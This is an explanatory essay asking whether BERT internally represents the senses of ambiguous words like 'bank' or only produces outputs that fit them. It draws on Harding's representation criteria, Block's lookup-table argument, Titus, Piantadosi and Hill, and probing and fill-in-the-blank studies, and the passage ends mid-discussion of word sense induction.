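# Does BERT represent word meanings, or only behave as if it did?

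## What it means to say that BERT knows a word's senses

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that four researchers at Google released in 2018. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in a text, and BERT assigns them to the words that could fill a gap. People have mostly used BERT by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as tagging names or answering questions about a paragraph. It is not a chatbot, and people do not use it to write prose.

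BERT is tiny by the standards of 2026, but it still matters for questions about word meaning because so much of the research on them used BERT or a close variant such as RoBERTa. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT, and *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning* (Pavlick, 2021) described it as the model that researchers on syntactic and semantic representation had analysed most. Researchers often write that BERT "knows", "captures" or "distinguishes" the senses of a word such as "bank". Such a claim can be about what happens inside the model or only about its output, and the difference is hard to see without some idea of what the model contains.

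### How BERT processes a sentence

To process the sentence "We sat on the bank and watched the river," BERT first splits it into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary with 30,000 entries. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. In an example from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". BERT also adds a marker at the start of the sequence and another at the end.

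Each token then gets a starting vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two versions that Devlin and colleagues describe, and 1,024 in the larger. The starting vector is the sum of three learned lists of numbers: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second passage of the input, since BERT can take two passages at once. The list for the token "bank" is the same in every sentence, so nothing in the starting vector distinguishes a river bank from a savings bank.

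If anything separates the two, it is the twelve layers that come next. Each layer updates every token's list by a procedure called attention, which mixes in information from the other tokens. A layer has twelve attention "heads" working in parallel. In each head, BERT computes three further vectors from every token's current list: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the head multiplies the query of "bank" with the key of each token in the sentence, "river" included, and turns the scores into weights. The result is the weighted sum of the values:

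head(bank) = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, with wⱼ = softmaxⱼ(q_bank · kⱼ / √d)

Here j runs over all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If "river" gets a large weight, the new list for "bank" contains a lot from "river". Because "river" comes after "bank", a model that reads strictly from left to right could not use it at this point. BERT can, which is why it is called "bidirectional".

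The layer then combines the results of its twelve heads, runs them through a small ordinary network, and adds the old list back in along the way. The result is a hidden state, which is the list of numbers that BERT computes for one word, in its sentence, at one layer. So "bank" has twelve hidden states in this sentence and twelve others in the next. In studies, "the BERT embedding" of a word typically means the last of the twelve, as Rogers and colleagues note. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, write that averaging the last four layers is also common.

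One step remains, from the last hidden state h to the output. Jurafsky and Martin write it as

y = softmax(h Eᵀ)

where E is a table with one vector for each vocabulary item. The multiplication gives 30,000 scores and softmax makes them into probabilities. This is the output distribution: the probabilities that BERT assigns to every vocabulary item for a given position. The vocabulary has a single entry for "bank", so BERT has no way to output "bank, the sloping kind". Whatever its outputs reveal about senses has to show in other words, for instance in whether "muddy" or "profitable" gets the higher probability in a gap nearby.

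Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random. It replaces eight in ten of these with a mask (a marker for a gap), swaps one in ten for a random word ("my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple"), and leaves the rest unchanged. BERT has to predict the original token in each chosen place. The penalty is −log P(original token), and the program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. BERT also has to predict whether the second passage of the input followed the first in its source.

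BERT's training uses no sense labels. When the hidden word is "bank", the right answer is "bank" for both the river and the savings account, so the training never directly rewards BERT for telling them apart. Distinguishing them can help indirectly, because the two senses tend to appear near different words, and a model that separates them may predict hidden words nearby more accurately. Whether training produced such a distinction is an empirical question. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against settling such questions from the training task alone. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model can only be predicting words, and so cannot have any more sophisticated capability, because it was trained to predict words.

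### Senses and lists of senses

A word sense is one of the meanings of a word form, usually as a dictionary or similar resource lists it. "Bank" has one sense for the institution that takes deposits and lends money, and another for the sloping land beside water. Linguists call this homonymy, where one form has unrelated meanings. In polysemy, one form has related meanings, such as "newspaper" for an object and for a company. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Word Senses and WordNet*, point out that "bank" shows both, because it can also mean the institution's building. "School", "university" and "hospital" can also mean either an organisation or its building. Usage of these terms varies, though. Jurafsky and Martin apply "polysemy" to any ambiguity of sense and call the related kind "structured polysemy", so a result about "polysemous words" may well cover homonyms.

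There are tests for how many senses a word has, but no procedure settles every case. One test is to join two uses in a single phrase. An airline can serve breakfast and serve Philadelphia, but "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds wrong, which is evidence that "serve" has two senses. Differences in truth conditions or grammar also count as evidence. Dictionaries tend to divide senses finely because that helps learners, but a coarser division is enough for many computational purposes.

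Most research takes its senses from WordNet, a large online database that lists each word's senses with short definitions. Such a list is called a sense inventory. WordNet gives "bass" eight senses, including a singer, an instrument and several kinds of fish. Penn reports in *Word sense disambiguation*, a set of lecture slides, that 79 per cent of English words have only one sense in WordNet, but that words with more than one are used so often that they account for 84 per cent of the word occurrences in the British National Corpus.

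Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which sense from an inventory, such as WordNet, a word has in a given sentence. BERT has no outputs for senses, so someone has to add a component that links its hidden states to the inventory. Any success may then be partly due to that component. Also, an inventory lists separate senses, whereas hidden states vary continuously. A model could group the uses of "bank" sensibly and still divide them differently from WordNet.

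### The two readings

Consider a typical sentence: "BERT distinguishes the senses of *bank*."

On the representational reading, to say that BERT knows the senses of "bank" means that when the word occurs in a sentence, some of BERT's internal states carry information about whether it refers to the institution or the slope, and BERT uses that information to compute its output.

On the behavioural reading, saying that BERT knows the senses of "bank" means that its output distributions for sentences containing the word vary with the sense as a competent speaker's expectations would, whatever happens inside the model.

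On the representational reading, BERT encodes information about a word's senses and uses that information to produce its outputs. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because, as Millière and Buckner stress, a model may encode information that plays no part in producing its outputs. The behavioural reading involves only one claim, but a demanding one, because it covers all the sentences a speaker could handle and not just those in a test set. Pavlick draws a similar distinction between research methods that evaluate the outputs a model produces for given inputs and those that examine the form of its internal states.

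Neither reading implies the other. Whether a model distinguishes a word's senses internally and whether its outputs fit the sense are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations of answers. A model distinguishes the senses internally when its hidden states for the word differ in a way that lines up with the sense across many sentences. A difference alone isn't enough. Attention mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the hidden states of "bank" differ between any two sentences with different wording, even two about the same river.

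A model may distinguish a word's senses internally and also produce outputs that fit them. For example, its hidden states for "bank" might fall into two groups, and it might give a higher probability to "muddy" when "bank" means the slope and to "profitable" when it means the institution. This is presumably what most people mean when they say that a model knows a word's senses. Even then, the claim that the model represents the senses could be false, because the two groups might exist without affecting its predictions. In "The bank of the river was ___", attention lets the model fill the blank using "river" directly, without going through "bank".

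BERT may distinguish a word's senses internally and still give outputs that do not fit the intended sense. Suppose that its hidden states distinguish river banks from financial banks, but "closed" follows "the bank was" so often in the training text that the model predicts it for river banks as well. Pavlick treats a language model as two processes, one that turns text into internal states and another that turns those states into behaviour, and argues that the first can work well while the second goes wrong. A model could then encode the right relations between concepts and still produce nonsense, if the nonsense resembled its training text more closely than the truth did.

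The outputs may also fit without any inner distinction between senses. An extreme example is Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a huge database of possible exchanges and returning the stored reply. A similar table could hold perfect probabilities for every sentence with "bank" without keeping track of senses. Millière and Buckner make clear that today's language models are not literally like this, since they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A more realistic example is a model that raises the probability of "muddy" whenever "river" is nearby and ignores "bank". It will do well until it meets a sentence such as "The bank beside the river approved her ___". Careful testing can reveal that kind of shortcut, but no test of outputs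 could distinguish the perfect table from a model that tracks senses.

Finally, a model may have neither. Older methods such as word2vec gave each word one fixed vector. "Bank" therefore had the same vector whether it meant a lender or the side of a river (Surdeanu and Valenzuela-Escárcega, 2024, *Contextualized Embeddings and Transformer Networks*). A system that predicted the neighbours of "bank" from this vector alone would predict the same ones for both senses.

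### Two uses of "representation"

The word "representation" in BERT's name has the loose meaning common in machine learning. Millière and Buckner describe this use as covering any pattern of activity that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. By that standard, every hidden state is a representation. Even a copy of BERT with random weights instead of trained ones would have twelve representations of "bank" for each sentence containing the word.

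Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually use "representation" in a stronger sense, for a state that stands for something, can therefore misrepresent it, and helps explain what the system does next. Suppose BERT completes "The bank approved her ___" with "canoe". If we use the word this way, one possible explanation is that a hidden state for "bank" stood for a riverbank when the sentence was about a financial institution. The looser sense, in which a representation is just a list of numbers between two layers, doesn't allow that explanation, because such a list can't misrepresent anything.

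The representational reading needs the strong use, and writers can easily slip from the loose use into the strong one. Jurafsky and Martin describe contextual embeddings, the vectors that a model like BERT computes for words in context, as "vectors representing some aspect of the meaning of a token in context". This is a harmless description of what the vectors are useful for in engineering, but using it to answer whether BERT represents senses would assume what is in dispute.

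### Where the inside ends

The distinction between BERT's internal states and its output also needs some care, because the last hidden state feeds the output directly. In the formula y = softmax(h Eᵀ), only h changes from sentence to sentence, so two sentences that give a gap the same last hidden state must give it the same output distribution. If the outputs vary with the sense, the last hidden state must vary too. Having "no inner distinction" therefore means that the internal differences concern something other than the sense, such as which words are nearby or which word BERT is about to output.

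The output distribution also nearly determines the last hidden state. BERT computes the distribution's 30,000 scores from only 768 numbers, so almost any change in the last hidden state changes the distribution, although the effect may be far too small to matter. For a gap, then, the last hidden state and the output distribution hold nearly the same information in two formats, and finding the sense in the hidden state adds little to finding its effects in the distribution.

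The last hidden state of "bank" itself presents a different problem. Attention moves information between positions only within the layers, so after the twelfth and final layer, this state can affect the output distribution only at the position of "bank", where the input normally already contains the word. Even if the sense of "bank" can be found in this state, the state cannot have influenced BERT's prediction for a gap three words later, though the hidden states of earlier layers could have.

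## What would make a hidden state a representation of a sense

The last hidden state of "bank" could carry the word's sense perfectly and still have no effect on what BERT predicts three words later. So finding the sense in a hidden state is not enough to show that BERT represents it. Philosophers have long debated what else is needed, mostly for minds and brains. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns conditions that many of them accept into tests for models like BERT.

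### Information, use and error

Harding divides a model into two parts at a chosen point. The upstream part computes a vector h from the input, and the downstream part computes the output from h. For "bank", h could be the word's hidden state after the eighth layer. The first eight layers are then upstream, and the last four are downstream, together with the step that produces the probabilities. A claim that holds at the eighth layer may fail at another, such as the third.

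Harding's information criterion is that the hidden states bear information about the property in question, here the sense of "bank". It applies to the whole collection of states that the model computes over many sentences, because a single list of 768 numbers is informative only in comparison with others. The measure is mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the sense, H(Z) is the uncertainty about it before seeing the hidden state h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty after. If "bank" means a slope in half the sentences and a lender in the other half, H(Z) is 1 bit, and states that always determine the sense carry 1 bit of information about it. Since H(Z | h) is hard to compute directly, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each sense. The probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than H(Z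 | h). In this example, an error of 0.2 bits would therefore mean that the states carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the sense.

The use criterion is that the model uses this information to perform its task. Harding's test is to reduce the information about the sense in h, leave the rest of h alone, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Researchers call such a deliberate change to a hidden state an intervention. Without information about the sense of "bank", BERT should become less certain whether "muddy" or "profitable" belongs in a nearby gap. If it switched from "muddy" to "mud", the output would also be worse, but probably because the intervention had damaged information about grammar.

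In Harding's simplest case, the output depends entirely on h, but BERT's later layers receive the hidden states of all the tokens, not just that of "bank". BERT could therefore use the sense without using the state of "bank", because another token's state may also carry it. If h were defined as all the states of a layer together, nothing would bypass it. But h would then include the state of "river", so it would hardly be surprising if a probe could read the sense from it.

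Harding's remaining criterion is that a state must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding imagines a version of BERT, fine-tuned to detect ungrammatical sentences, that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher who suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation holds for a given hidden state only if changing the state to mark "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

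The same test works for "The bank by the river raised its fees." Suppose "river" shifts the state of "bank" to where the states for riverbanks normally lie, and BERT then predicts "muddy" in a later gap. If moving the state back to where the states for financial banks lie makes "profitable" more likely, the state misrepresented the sense. If the outputs stay the same, the mistake arose elsewhere. A state that carries no information about the sense fails to represent it, rather than misrepresenting it.

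Harding describes the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. They are also relative to a task. A component that researchers add to BERT to choose WordNet senses may use information in the hidden states that BERT itself does not use when it fills gaps.

### A toy case

A very small model is enough to show how information and use can come apart. Suppose that it reads a sentence containing "bank" and has to describe the bank as either "muddy" or "profitable". For each sentence it computes a state of two numbers, (a, b). The first number, a, is 1 if the sentence contains a water word such as "river", and −1 if it doesn't. The second, b, is 1 if "bank" means the slope and −1 if it means the institution, and it is never wrong. The output is

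P(muddy) = σ(u·a + v·b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where σ turns any number into a probability, and u and v are the output weights. The table gives the results for two choices of weights.

| Sentence | State (a, b) | P(muddy) if u = 2, v = 0 | P(muddy) if u = 0, v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank slopes down to the river. | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The bank raised its fees. | (−1, −1) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
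| The bank by the river raised its fees. | (1, −1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Moss grew on the steep bank. | (−1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A probe that reads b always identifies the sense correctly. But if v = 0, b does not affect the output, so changing b from 1 to −1 in the first sentence leaves P(muddy) at 0.88. This model meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion. It gets the first two sentences right only because water words usually go with slopes, and it gets the other two wrong.

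With u = 0 and v = 2, all four outputs fit the sense. Changing b in the first sentence now lowers P(muddy) from 0.88 to 0.12. The states have not changed, so the probe still scores 100 per cent. No probe could distinguish the two models, because a probe receives only the states, and the models differ in what happens after them. A test set of sentences like the first two could not distinguish them either.

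A model can also use the sense only partly. If both weights are 1, P(muddy) for the first sentence is again 0.88, and changing b lowers it to 0.5. This model relies equally on the sense and the water word.

Distances between states can mislead in another way. Researchers often compare hidden states by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Suppose a were 10 or −10 instead of 1 or −1. The slope by the river, (10, 1), and the lender by the river, (10, −1), would then have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while the two slopes, (10, 1) and (−10, 1), would have a similarity of −0.98. These similarities would correctly show that the states group sentences by water words, but they would not show that b still gives the sense and that the model with v = 2 still uses it.

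In BERT, the counterpart of v = 0 would be in the later layers. An attention head's learned weights can cancel some differences between states and preserve others. Because each layer adds its input back to its output, a difference that no head passes on can still survive in the state of "bank", where a probe could read it.

### Whether fitting outputs are enough

The two toy models give the same outputs for some sentences and different ones for others. The lookup-table machine in Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, is a harder case, because its behaviour matches an intelligent speaker's in every possible conversation of a given length. Block's subject was intelligence, but the argument carries over to gaps in sentences:

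1. BERT takes passages of limited length, written in a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so the number of possible inputs is finite.
2. For a finite number of inputs, a table could list the probabilities that fit a competent speaker's expectations.
3. A machine that looked up its outputs in this table would match the speaker on every input, including those that nobody ever tries.
4. The machine would not work out the sense of any word. It would find the right row and copy the entry.
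5. Two systems can therefore agree in all their actual and possible outputs and still differ in how they produce them.

Nobody could build the lookup table, because passages of just ten tokens would need about 6 × 10⁴⁴ rows. The conclusion that behaviour does not logically determine inner organisation still holds. But a model of BERT's size must have some more compact way of producing its outputs, and keeping track of senses is one candidate. Good outputs can therefore be evidence that BERT represents senses, though they don't prove it.

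Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, reaches a similar conclusion without an impossible machine, arguing that several different inner structures can produce almost any pattern of behaviour that isn't very simple. We also see only the behaviour of other people, but Titus replies that we have more evidence about their minds, because their behaviour is far more varied, their brains resemble our own, and each of us knows our own mind from the inside. BERT shares neither our brains nor our evolutionary history, so we lack this evidence in its case.

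Block draws the stronger conclusion that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that intelligence depends on the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processes. Someone could accept this reply and still accept step 5, and the distinction between the two readings requires only step 5.

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between performance, how a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. Millière and Buckner call performance "at best defeasible evidence" of competence. A model can score well because its training data included the test items or similar ones, or because some surface pattern correlates with the right answers. It can also score badly for reasons that have little to do with the ability, such as a bias toward a common phrase like "the bank was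 closed".

One can object that competence is just performance that is general and robust. Researchers could discover that a model relies on the word "river" by giving it sentences about lenders beside rivers and seeing it fail, but that is also a test of performance. If the model passed that test and every other variation, there would be no failures left to explain by a lack of competence.

The toy case partly supports this objection, because the last two sentences in the table distinguish the two models by their outputs alone. Block's machine would pass every such test, so on this view it would be competent with "bank". That sounds odd, but a defender of the behavioural reading can accept it, because the reading concerns outputs "whatever happens inside". The objection cannot save the representational reading, though, because the machine has no hidden states that could carry a sense.

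In practice, nobody can test every variation, so a claim of robust performance always covers some untested sentences. Someone could use the toy model's weights to predict its outputs for those sentences. More generally, knowing how a model produces its outputs gives better grounds for predicting its behaviour, so even a researcher who cares only about behaviour has a reason to study the model's internal workings.

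Failures raise a further problem for the objection. If BERT predicts "closed" for a river bank, on this view it is just less competent with "bank". Separating competence from performance lets us ask whether BERT missed the river sense, or registered it but a common phrase outweighed it. These are different faults, and changing the hidden state of "bank" could help to tell them apart. So the distinction is worth keeping on the representational reading, though the behavioural reading doesn't need it.

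### Word statistics or meaning

Titus proposes that a system understands meanings only if the semantic relationships among its states causally explain how it works and what it does. She calls this the Functioning Criterion. She distinguishes understanding meaning from merely carrying semantic information, which a vector does if its formal properties correlate well enough with meaning. Titus grants that even word2vec's vectors carry semantic information.

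Titus's requirement resembles Harding's distinction between information and use, but it is more demanding because an explanation in terms of meaning has to be better than one in terms of other properties that go along with meaning. The toy model with v = 2 uses b, which tracks the sense by stipulation, but we can't stipulate what a number in BERT tracks.

Titus's rival explanation is the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words meaningfully and systematically, so the statistics of which words occur together correlate strongly with meaning. A model trained to predict words becomes sensitive to these statistics, and Titus argues that this sensitivity alone can produce text that looks meaningful. She thinks this explanation should be the default because it is simpler than one that also credits the model with sensitivity to meaning. She applies it to word2vec, BERT and ChatGPT.

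In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017, Bhatia found the same pattern in three models that give each word one fixed vector. The average vector for the description was closer to the vector for "feminist bank teller" than to the one for "bank teller". Bhatia suggested that similar vectors might underlie human judgement. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist", so the models can produce this result without representing what a feminist is.

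That seems a good explanation of the Linda result, but it is less clear that it should be the default for everything BERT does. The simpler explanation is preferable only if it explains the results equally well, and someone has to check this case by case. Titus does not claim to have shown that such models lack sensitivity to meaning. She agrees that training for prediction could in principle produce this sensitivity, but finds the existing causal study of BERT unconvincing, partly because it used a version of BERT with extra training on labelled sentences.

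Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue instead that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its conceptual role, that is, how it relates to other concepts. Their example is "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of glass, be a barcode, or be too small to see. It is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. A word can also have a meaning without referring to anything, as "perpetual motion machine" shows.

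On this view, the two senses of "bank" would be two roles, one tied to loans, deposits and interest, and the other to rivers, mud and erosion. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements.

Piantadosi and Hill's view differs from the behavioural reading because they define conceptual role by the relations among a system's internal states. Block's machine would therefore not qualify merely by giving the right outputs. They conclude that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to find out what it means, because nobody can infer this from its architecture, training data or training objective. On this point they differ most sharply from Titus, who takes the training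 objective as a reason to favour the Statistical Hypothesis until other evidence comes in.

Conceptual role theory has its own problems. Millière and Buckner point out that if meaning depends on a whole network of relations, a change in one part could change every meaning in it. They add that Block questioned whether conceptual role is content at all or only helps to determine it. It is also unclear whether correlations learned from text amount to the inferential roles the theory needs. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies of the geometry of word vectors as support, but the toy case suggests that a pattern of distances is not a role unless something downstream depends on it.

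### Why the two are hard to tell apart

Suppose researchers found a difference in BERT's hidden states that separates "bank" meaning a slope from "bank" meaning a lender, and showed that BERT uses it. Titus could still ask whether the difference tracks the sense of "bank" or the words that tend to appear around it, since the two nearly always go together in ordinary text. Harding accepts that two properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can change one without the other. There may then be no fact about which of them the state represents.

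Sentences like "The bank by the river raised its fees" help show whether a hidden state reflects the sense of "bank" or just a nearby water word, because "river" suggests a riverbank even though the sentence is about a financial institution. But they test only one cue. "Moss grew on the steep bank" has no water word, though "moss" and "steep" also tend to occur near mentions of slopes. A sceptic can always suggest that the hidden state reflects some subtler pattern in the surrounding words.

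BERT's only input is tokens, so anything it does with senses must depend on patterns of tokens. If "word co-occurrence" covers every such pattern, the Statistical Hypothesis is compatible with any experimental result. Titus's definition is nearly that broad, since it includes the probability that a given word comes next in a string. Any state that helps BERT predict a missing word helps it compute a probability of much the same kind. A person who reads "bank" in an isolated sentence also has only the other words to show which sense is meant, although that person knows about rivers and lenders from elsewhere.

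To test whether a hidden state represents a word's sense or only a statistic that correlates with it, researchers have to pick a particular statistic, such as the number of words about water in the sentence. They can then look for sentences where that statistic predicts the wrong sense, and check whether the hidden states and outputs follow the statistic or the sense. Each statistic ruled out this way strengthens the case that the hidden states represent the sense, though there will always be others to test.

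The misrepresentation criterion has the same problem. Millière and Buckner give an example in which flies normally cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. The state may mean "fly" and occasionally be wrong, or it may mean "fly or bee" and always be right. Similarly, if "river" shifts the state of "bank" in a sentence about a lender, the state may misrepresent the sense or correctly represent the presence of a water-related word.

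The usual solution is to say that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and a model's training would determine that function. BERT's training favoured whatever improved its predictions of masked words. Tracking either the sense or the water words can improve them, so the training does not clearly select one over the other. It favours the sense only to the extent that the training text contained sentences where the two diverge and the sense gives the better prediction.

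Researchers also disagree about whether a representation of a word's meaning must be related to something outside the text. Titus finds it plausible that a representation that means "dog" must be related to dogs in some way, whereas Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role. Harding sets the issue aside and considers properties describable in linguistic terms. That scope is probably enough for the question about BERT, because a hidden state could represent "bank" as having one sense and not the other whether or not it refers to any river bank.

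If senses are understood this way, the two readings make different predictions about the evidence researchers can collect. In the table, "no prediction" means the reading is compatible with any result.

| Evidence | Representational reading | Behavioural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Output tests | Outputs depend on the sense in at least some sentences. They can still be wrong if a state misrepresents the sense or a later step goes wrong. | Outputs fit the sense wherever a competent speaker's expectations would, even if nearby words suggest the other sense. |
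| Probes | A suitable probe can read the sense from some hidden states, including in new sentences. | No prediction about the hidden states of "bank". |
| Distances between hidden states | Some difference between states goes with the sense. It may be small beside other differences, so uses with the same sense need not be closest together. | No prediction. |
| Interventions | Changing only the information about the sense moves the outputs towards words that fit the other sense. | No prediction. |

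## Evidence from BERT's outputs

The most direct way to test BERT's outputs is to give it a sentence with a gap and look at the probabilities it assigns to possible fillers. BERT was trained largely to fill gaps, so researchers don't have to train it further or add anything to it, and the results are due to BERT alone.

### Category words, negation and roles

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested several of BERT's abilities with fill-in-the-blank sentences. In one set, the missing word is a category, as in "A robin is a ___", which a competent speaker would complete with "bird". The set pairs 18 concrete nouns, from a 1983 study of human subjects, with nine categories: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable. Ettinger found that BERT reliably retrieves the category.

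BERT was, however, clearly insensitive to how negation changes a sentence's meaning. For example, "bird" is a good completion of "A robin is a ___", but it makes "A robin is not a ___" false. BERT also struggled to predict events from the roles of the people involved. "The reporter asked which burglar the detective had ___" and "The reporter asked which detective the burglar had ___" contain the same words, but "arrested" fits the first much better.

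These weaknesses suggest that BERT's predictions depend heavily on which words are nearby, and less on how the words fit together than a speaker's would. BERT may therefore fail on sentences like "The bank by the river raised its fees", where "river" is nearby but "bank" means a financial institution. This evidence is indirect, though, because the negation and role-reversal tests don't test word senses.

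In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT's success with "A robin is a ___" reflects any general knowledge about robins. If it does, BERT should also complete "Robins are ___" with "birds". They tried both forms on Ettinger's 18 nouns and on a larger set of 576 items, and counted an answer as right if BERT gave the correct category a higher probability than any of the other eight. For comparison, they also picked the category whose fixed word2vec vector was most similar to the noun's. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

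| Test | BERT, 18 items | word2vec, 18 items | BERT, 576 items | word2vec, 576 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular ("A robin is a ___") | 100 | 83 | 68 | 61 |
| Plural ("Robins are ___") | 78 | 100 | 44 | 55 |
| Both forms right | 78 | 83 | 37 | 44 |

In the plural, BERT's first choice was "flowers" for robins and "trees" for cars. On the larger set, BERT got both the singular and plural right less often than word2vec, which doesn't process the sentence. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on one kind of sentence does not show that BERT understands a concept.

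BERT's singular scores depend on the phrase "is a", which signals a category, as well as on word association. When Ravichander and colleagues left the phrase out and gave BERT only "robin ___", its accuracy fell from 100 to 44 per cent on the small set and from 68 to 31 per cent on the large one. The wording may also explain part of the gap between singular and plural scores. The singular sentence for bumblebees was "A bumblebee is an ___", and "insect" is the only one of the nine categories that begins with a vowel. The plural sentence lacks this clue. That can't explain the mistakes about robins and cars, but it may have inflated the singular scores for insects.

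In a further test, Ravichander and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced a noun in each with a gap. One sentence describes a surgeon making tiny fractures in a bone with an awl. The word "awl" is removed, and the right answer is "tool". BERT chose the right category for 74 per cent of 186 such sentences, while always guessing the most common category would have scored 32 per cent. This shows that BERT often predicts the right kind of thing from context. It can't show that BERT links awls to tools, because the word "awl" isn't in the input.

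Limiting the categories BERT can choose from also makes the task easier. When it could choose from its whole vocabulary, its top answer was the right category for only 23 per cent of the 576 items. In *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, Hanna and Mareček report that BERT got up to 57 per cent right in a setting where it could produce every correct answer. They also found that it did better than other unsupervised methods of finding category words. How much BERT seems to know about categories therefore depends a lot on how the question is asked.

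Ravichander and colleagues built their larger set from nouns that have only one sense in WordNet. This was sensible for their purpose, but it is the main limitation for the question about senses, because the set cannot test whether BERT confuses one sense of a noun with another.

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, worked with word senses and tested whether BERT's classifications were consistent along a chain of IS-A relations. For example, a humanoid is a kind of automaton and an automaton is a kind of artefact, so a humanoid must be a kind of artefact. They drew 1,665 such chains from WordNet, with an example sentence for each sense. Each chain gives three pairs of senses, 4,995 in all, and they added the same number of pairs in which neither sense was a kind of the other. The method classified 72.6 per cent of the test pairs correctly. When it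 classified both links of a chain correctly, it also got the conclusion right 82.4 per cent of the time.

These answers don't come from BERT's output distribution, although Lin and Ng describe them as BERT's predictions. The method joins the last hidden states of the two words into one list, finds the most similar list in a training set, and copies its label. Nothing in this procedure makes the three answers about a chain agree, so some of the inconsistency may come from the method and not from BERT. The 82.4 per cent compares with 66.2 per cent of conclusions right over all chains, so the method was more likely to get the conclusion right when it got the links right.

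### Words that could stand in for "bank"

BERT can output words that would fit in place of "bank", although it can't output a sense. If it outputs "shore" for one sentence and "lender" for another, these substitutes may show which sense of "bank" fits each sentence.

Marquart, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Text Analysis and Deep Learning*, applied this idea to articles from the *Harvard Business Review*. When they hid the word "leader" in a sentence about a leader who entertains unreasonable ideas, the model gave "physicist" a probability of 0.455 and "scientist" 0.260, followed by "science" (0.024), "result" and "company" (0.020 each) and "designer" (0.016). Marquart and colleagues treat the whole distribution as a description of the sense in which the writer used "leader". By that standard, nearly every occurrence has its own sense, because the probabilities change with each sentence.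 Reducing these to a handful of senses requires grouping sentences with similar substitutes.

A small example with made-up probabilities shows how the grouping works. Each row omits other words, which share the remaining probability.

| Sentence | shore | slope | lender | company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They tied the boat up at the bank. | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moss grew on the steep bank. | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
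| The bank approved her loan. | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The bank raised its fees. | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The cosine similarity is 0.6 between the first two rows, 0.8 between the last two, and 0 between any other pair. A common method, agglomerative clustering, starts with every sentence in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. It would first merge the sentences about the loan and the fees, then the ones about the boat and the moss. If it stops there, the two groups match the two senses of "bank". But if the researcher had set it to stop merging below a similarity of 0.7, the sentences about the boat and the moss would have stayed apart, giving "bank" three senses. The number of senses therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of when to stop merging.

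A more basic problem is that the simplest version of the method hides the word "bank" from BERT. BERT would propose the same substitutes if the hidden word were "jetty" or "insurer". So the groups are groups of contexts, and only the researcher knows that the same word was missing from all of them. A 2019 system by Amrami and Goldberg adds linguistic patterns to get better substitutes. A pattern such as "the bank and the ___" keeps the word in the sentence, so the substitutes can depend on the word as well as its context.

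Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested Amrami and Goldberg's system with substitutes from the larger version of BERT. Word sense induction is the task of grouping a word's uses by sense without a list of senses. The main measure, B-cubed, is based on two figures for each occurrence of a word, the share of its group that has the same sense and the share of all occurrences with that sense that are in its group. The score combines the averages of the two figures.

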